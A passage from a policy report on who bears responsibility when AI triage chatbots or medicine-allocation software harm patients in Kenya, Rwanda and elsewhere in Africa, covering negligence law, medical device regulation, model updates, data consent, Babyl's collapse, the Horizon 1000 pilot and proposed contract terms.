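An incident record can help a service correct its software, but it doesn't compensate the patient or settle who was at fault. Several parties share the work. A supplier such as OpenAI provides the model, and an operator such as Jacaranda Health builds it into a service. The health ministry permits or buys the service, a funder pays for it, and a health worker acts on the results. Other parties may also be involved. In Nigeria, for example, the mobile phone company MTN is a partner in a four-year, $25 million programme that aims to reach 500,000 women with AI tools by 2030, according to Gioino (2026) in *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform*.

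### A woman told to wait

Suppose a woman in her eighth month of pregnancy texts a chatbot about a severe headache and blurred vision. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a disorder that involves high blood pressure and can cause seizures. The software rates the message as routine and tells her to rest. She has a seizure that night and loses the baby.

In a country with English-style law, such as Kenya, she would usually have to prove negligence. This means showing that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused her loss by doing so. Proving the cause is likely to be hardest, because the operator can argue that she might not have reached a hospital in time even with the right advice. She also lacks most of the evidence. Her phone shows her message and the reply, but the operator has the urgency score, the threshold and the instructions it gave the model.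 The supplier may have further logs, which it may delete within weeks.

The operator bears the most responsibility, because it chose the model, set the threshold and decided how many nurses to employ. If its tests had shown that the software often missed headaches like hers and it launched anyway, her case against it would be strong. A nurse who never saw the message can't have handled it carelessly. A clinical officer who dismisses a correct red alert is in a harder position, because the software has recorded both the warning and the response. It would be unfair to use that record against an officer who sees 60 patients a day without also disclosing how many of the alerts were wrong.

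Clinics and patients may struggle to recover damages from the supplier. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the past year's fees. Penda Health, whose LLM would cost about $16,000 a year, could recover very little under such a cap, and a service that gets its model free might recover nothing. A patient hasn't signed the contract, so the cap may not apply to her, but she would have to sue a foreign company.

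A complaint costs less than a lawsuit, and Kenya's *Digital Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations, 2025* provide for complaints, investigations and appeals. They exclude complaints about personal data, which presumably go to the data protection commissioner. In India, consumer courts hear many medical negligence cases, but generally not those about services that are free for everyone. That could exclude users of a free WhatsApp helpline.

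The table lists what each party can reasonably be said to owe in this case and in the next one, given what it controls.

| | A chatbot tells a woman to wait | A program leaves a clinic without medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Honest test results, notice of changes, help with investigations | Working software, a list of known weaknesses |
| Operator | A safe threshold, enough nurses, a search for missed cases | Clean data, checks of unusual proposals, fast correction of errors |
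| Ministry | Review before launch, supervision, a complaints office | A published rule for dividing stock, an emergency reserve |
| Funder | Money for nurses and monitoring as well as software | Early warning of late or smaller supplies |
| Health worker | Reasonable care with the messages they see | Accurate stock reports, early warning of low stock |
| Holder of the records | Operator, and partly the supplier | Supply agency, district store and clinic |

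### A clinic left without medicine

Suppose a clinic needs 100 units of oxytocin, but the forecast is 60 because several of its reports are missing. As in the earlier example with three clinics, the clinic gets 50 units, when accurate forecasts would have given it 90. It runs out, and a woman bleeds to death after giving birth.

Of the 50 missing units, 10 are due to the national shortage and 40 to the wrong forecasts. The clinic can fairly complain about the 40, but someone first has to trace them, which requires the clinic's stock reports, the forecast, the proposed amount, any change by a planner, the warehouse invoice and the delivery note. An agency that keeps only the final amounts can't tell a bad forecast from a planner's mistake or a theft.

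Planners in Sierra Leone can override the program, so the agency can't simply blame the software for an allocation that its own staff approved. It would be just as wrong to blame a planner who had to check a thousand facilities without being warned which forecasts relied on very few records.

The clinic most needs an emergency delivery, followed by corrected data before the next quarter. A phone line to the district store can provide this much faster than a court. The family is in a weaker position because they may not know that software was involved, and courts are often reluctant to overrule governments on how to divide scarce resources. In 1997, South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to order dialysis for Thiagraj Soobramoney, whom a public hospital had turned away under its rationing rules. The court noted that nobody had suggested the rules were unreasonable or unfairly applied.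 A ministry can make that defence only if it can explain its own rule, which is a good reason to publish it.

### Whether a triage chatbot is a medical device

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mostly on what its manufacturer intends it for. According to RegDesk's *Kenya Medical Device Regulations*, Kenya's definition includes software intended for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. A chatbot that decides whether a pregnant woman's headache is an emergency probably meets that definition, while a service that only sends appointment reminders probably doesn't. OpenAI and its competitors sell general-purpose models, so the organisation that turns one into a triage service is likely to count as the manufacturer, which a small non-profit may not expect.

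A definition based on purpose also gives companies a reason to be vague. *Deceptive Stories About Scale* (2026), a study of Babyl's British parent company, Babylon Health, argues that the company obscured the nature of its AI and software to evade regulatory responsibility. Regulators therefore need to check how a product answers real messages as well as how its maker describes it.

A program that allocates medicine doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so it probably falls outside medical device rules, although one bad forecast can affect more patients than one bad chatbot reply.

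Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board regulates medical devices. The Star (2026) reported in April that a new guideline from the board required makers of medical software to prove that it is safe and accurate before selling it. Dawan Africa reports that the guideline covers standalone software and software inside a device. But *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called the guideline a draft, and *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in May that the board was still drafting its rules. Ngugi describes requirements that increase with risk and are strictest for tools that help diagnose illness or guide treatment. Until the guideline's status is clear, an operator should ask the board in writing which rules apply.

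A Kenyan chatbot may also need a certificate from the Digital Health Agency. The 2025 regulations provide for testing, a period of validity, unscheduled audits and revocation. The certificate applies to digital health products in general, so an allocation program might need one too.

Kenya may soon rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as well. Muchangi (2025) reported that a five-year health agreement with the United States commits Kenya to do so for some medical products by December 2026. That could save a small regulator a lot of work, but an American approval would be poor evidence of how a chatbot handles messages in Sheng. US law also exempts some software that advises health professionals from device rules, so Kenya would have no FDA decision to rely on for that software.

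Rwanda's regulator, the Rwanda FDA, discusses AI in the foreword to its 46-page *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025). The copy on the agency's website still has placeholder letters instead of a document number, so it may not be the final version. South Africa's health products regulator, SAHPRA, announced guidance in September 2025 in *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices*. Those who commented on it included PATH, a non-profit that itself evaluates medical AI in Africa.

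WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* is broader but not binding. It covers large multi-modal models, which include LLMs that also handle images or sound. It gives governments the primary responsibility for setting standards. It recommends that a regulator assess and approve models meant for health care, as far as resources permit, and that independent auditors check those in large-scale use. Gavi notes that WHO accepts some harm as inevitable and makes recommendations on liability.

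### When the model underneath changes

Regulators normally approve a particular product, and a significant change may need a new review. If the product uses a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change the product without any action by the operator. Suppliers also retire old models, so an operator can't indefinitely keep using the version it tested.

The US FDA lets makers agree with it in advance on which changes they may make and how they will test those changes. This suits chatbots because a full review of every update would leave patients with an old model for months, while no review would make the original approval meaningless. Even where no regulator requires it, an operator can rerun its tests whenever the model, the instructions or the threshold changes.

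As in the test before launch, totals can hide a problem in one language. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 15 of 300 emergencies, but the number missed in Sheng rises from 3 to 12. Overall sensitivity is still 95 percent, yet women who write in Sheng are much less safe.

### Consent and patients' messages

A woman who texts a chatbot about bleeding gives the operator her phone number, the stage of her pregnancy and her symptoms. If the service uses a hosted LLM, some of this may go to a company abroad. She has probably agreed to terms she didn't read, and her choice isn't very free if the chatbot is the only source of advice that night.

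A service needs a user's message to answer her, but it doesn't need permission to train future products on it. It can at least ask for that permission separately, and she should be able to refuse without losing the service. The *Deceptive Stories* study reports that Babylon gained access to public data in Britain and then closed it off for its own use.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and to be compensated for damage caused by violations. It is debatable whether a chatbot's "rest and wait" is a decision or only advice. The act is a poor remedy for bad medical advice, because an operator can protect a woman's data perfectly and still give her the wrong answer. Since 2025, Kenyan health facilities have also needed a data protection certificate, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Compliance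 update for healthcare providers* (2025).

Governments want control of the records too. Kenya is building a national health information system through which its Digital Health Agency will regulate access to health data (Clyde & Co, 2026). *The Digital Health (Data Exchange Component) Regulations, 2025* list a shared patient record and a national logistics platform among the system's parts, so records for both of the cases above could end up there. Rwanda's 2021 data protection law requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless they have a certificate to store it abroad. An operator using a hosted model has to settle where patient data will be stored before patients start using the service.

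### What became of Babylon's service in Rwanda

Babyl's closure shows how little time a ministry may get to prepare. On 7 August 2023, the day the parent company's rescue deal collapsed, Rwanda's health minister met the head of Babyl to draw up a contingency plan. Two weeks later, The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) quoted Babyl as saying it was operating without interruption and looking for investors. A former employee told allAfrica that Babyl stopped operating around 7 September. The ministry advised the public to go to the nearest health facility.

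The University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) puts the number of people whose care was disrupted at about 2.8 million, but that is the number of registered users, and only about half of those registered by 2020 had used the service. Babyl's claim of 4,000 consultations a day, cited by Telecare Aware, gives a better idea of the loss. According to *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, each avoided visit had saved rural patients about $2 to $3. Babyl also employed more than 600 people.

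Staff at health centres couldn't see Babyl's consultation records even while the service was running. Patients who went back to a health centre presumably arrived without that part of their history, and it is unclear who has the records now.

ICTworks blames foreign ownership for making Babyl vulnerable. This is partly right, because Rwanda had no control over a parent company that lost $221 million in 2022, but a Rwandan company can also go bankrupt. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* calls for clear rules on who is accountable. It contrasts Babyl with e-Sanjeevani, which the Indian government runs as part of its national system and which has provided over 10 million remote consultations.

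### Horizon 1000

The Gates Foundation, which subsidised Babyl with $2.2 million, is now funding another AI programme that starts in Rwanda. On 20 January 2026, the foundation and OpenAI announced a pilot to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028. The $50 million committed to the pilot includes technology and technical support as well as cash, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026).

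The $50 million total works out at $50,000 per clinic. Penda's LLM would cost only about $1,000 per clinic a year, which should leave plenty for internet connections, training and supervision, unless much of the total is computing credits. The announcement gives no breakdown and doesn't mention liability or complaints.

Rwanda planned to start testing AI tools in more than 50 clinics, according to Africanews's *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). A health ministry official said the tools would support clinical judgment, not replace it. The head of a Rwandan AI company warned that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to care. The aims include faster triage and earlier recognition of danger signs, according to allAfrica. HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries.

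Progress is hard to judge because allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan when Gates visited the country in July 2026, and gave no number for clinics already reached. Even if all the planned Rwandan clinics had started by then, they would be only about 5 percent of the target.

The Gates Foundation's influence is growing. In September it promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years, about 40 percent of it for health (allAfrica, *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI*, 2026). It also called for countries and communities to decide how their data is managed. Pollard observes that the foundation focuses less on funding safeguards than on spreading the benefits (*Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, 2026). Its chief executive, Mark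 Suzman, told Bishop that efficiencies from AI can't make up for government aid cuts (*Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, 2026). A ministry should take that seriously, because a grant that pays for software but not for the nurses who back it up gives the ministry a responsibility it can't meet.

### Software a government owns and software it rents

Sierra Leone's government owns its allocation system, so it can keep the same version for years, examine any forecast and store all the records itself. The system would still run if the university researchers who built it lost interest. But someone has to repair it and retrain the model each quarter, and if the system fails, the government has nobody else to hold responsible.

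A hosted LLM is far more capable and needs no data scientists to run it, but the ministry then depends on the supplier's prices and policies, and on the supplier staying in business. Free credits can hide this dependence until the grant ends, by which time the clinics have got used to the tool.

A ministry can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own server. It can then keep using the version it tested and avoid sending messages abroad. DeepSeek R1, which outscored local clinicians in the Rwandan comparison, is one such model. But running one for a whole country requires expensive computers and skilled staff, and the ministry or its contractor takes on the duties a supplier would otherwise have.

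For allocation, owning the model seems clearly better, because the model is small and the government already owns the data. For triage, relying on a hosted model may be worthwhile if the operator has tested a second one it can switch to.

### Which standard of safety to apply

Bill Gates argued in Rwanda that bringing AI to Africa only after it has benefited richer countries would deepen health inequality (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). When a regulator rejects a chatbot, someone who has no doctor is left with a neighbour's advice or none, so a chatbot that is worse than a good nurse may still be better than what she has. A long and expensive approval process could also drive away non-profits and leave the market to general chatbots that nobody has approved for triage.

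The University of Cape Town essay, by contrast, asks whether Babyl's patients were part of a large experiment without the safeguards that richer countries would expect. It argues that most patients don't know when software has shaped their care and have no real way to contest it. A low standard of care could also become permanent, because a government with a cheap chatbot may feel less pressure to hire nurses.

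Both can be right. Suppose 100 women have dangerous bleeding, and 60 of them would go to hospital without any advice. A chatbot tells 90 of the 100 to go, and 72 do. It tells the other 10 to wait, and they all stay at home. The chatbot has got 12 more women to hospital, but about 6 of the 10 it told to wait would otherwise have gone, and it has made them worse off.

The gain of 12 is a good argument for allowing the chatbot, but it doesn't settle what the 6 are owed. Patients the chatbot harms still deserve compensation, and they deserve honest information and a working complaints process as much as patients in London do. When deciding on approval, it is reasonable to compare the chatbot with the care people actually get, provided someone has measured that care. Approval could also expire on a set date unless the operator shows by then that the service helps.

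Compensation without proof of fault would avoid most of the difficulties in the pregnant woman's case. For PROMPTS, a levy of 10 cents for each of its roughly 700,000 yearly users would raise about $70,000, enough for 35 payments of $2,000. A payment of $2,000 is little for a lost child, but it is more than most families could hope to win in court. The fund's records would also show where the software fails.

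### Terms to agree before launch

A ministry can settle much of this in its contracts with the operator and the supplier. The periods and amounts below are starting points for negotiation.

1. The operator answers to patients first and recovers money from the supplier afterwards. A patient never has to work out which company caused the error.
2. The contract states what the software is for, who counts as its manufacturer and who applies for each approval.
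3. The supplier gives 90 days' notice before it changes or retires a model, except for urgent security fixes. The operator repeats the agreed tests in every language, and the ministry can refuse the new version if it misses more emergencies.
4. The operator keeps each message, reply, urgency rating and model version for at least as long as a patient can bring a claim. The ministry holds an up-to-date copy. Nobody trains other products on patients' messages without separate consent.
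5. Patients can complain free of charge by text or phone in their own language. A person replies within two working days, and someone outside the operator hears appeals.
6. Insurance or a no-fault fund covers serious harm. Any cap on the supplier's liability is a fixed sum, so that a free model doesn't come with a cap of zero.
7. Health workers aren't liable for following or rejecting advice in good faith and with reasonable care.
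8. The contract sets a minimum number of nurses on duty. If the operator falls below it, the service stops giving automated medical advice and sends patients a short list of danger signs and an emergency number.
9. For allocation software, the agency keeps the forecast, the proposal, any override and the final delivery for every clinic. A clinic that reports an error gets an answer within a week and, if stock exists, an emergency delivery.
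10. The operator deposits six months' running costs with a bank and a current copy of its own software and instructions with a third party. If it goes bankrupt, the ministry can use both to keep the service going while it finds a replacement.
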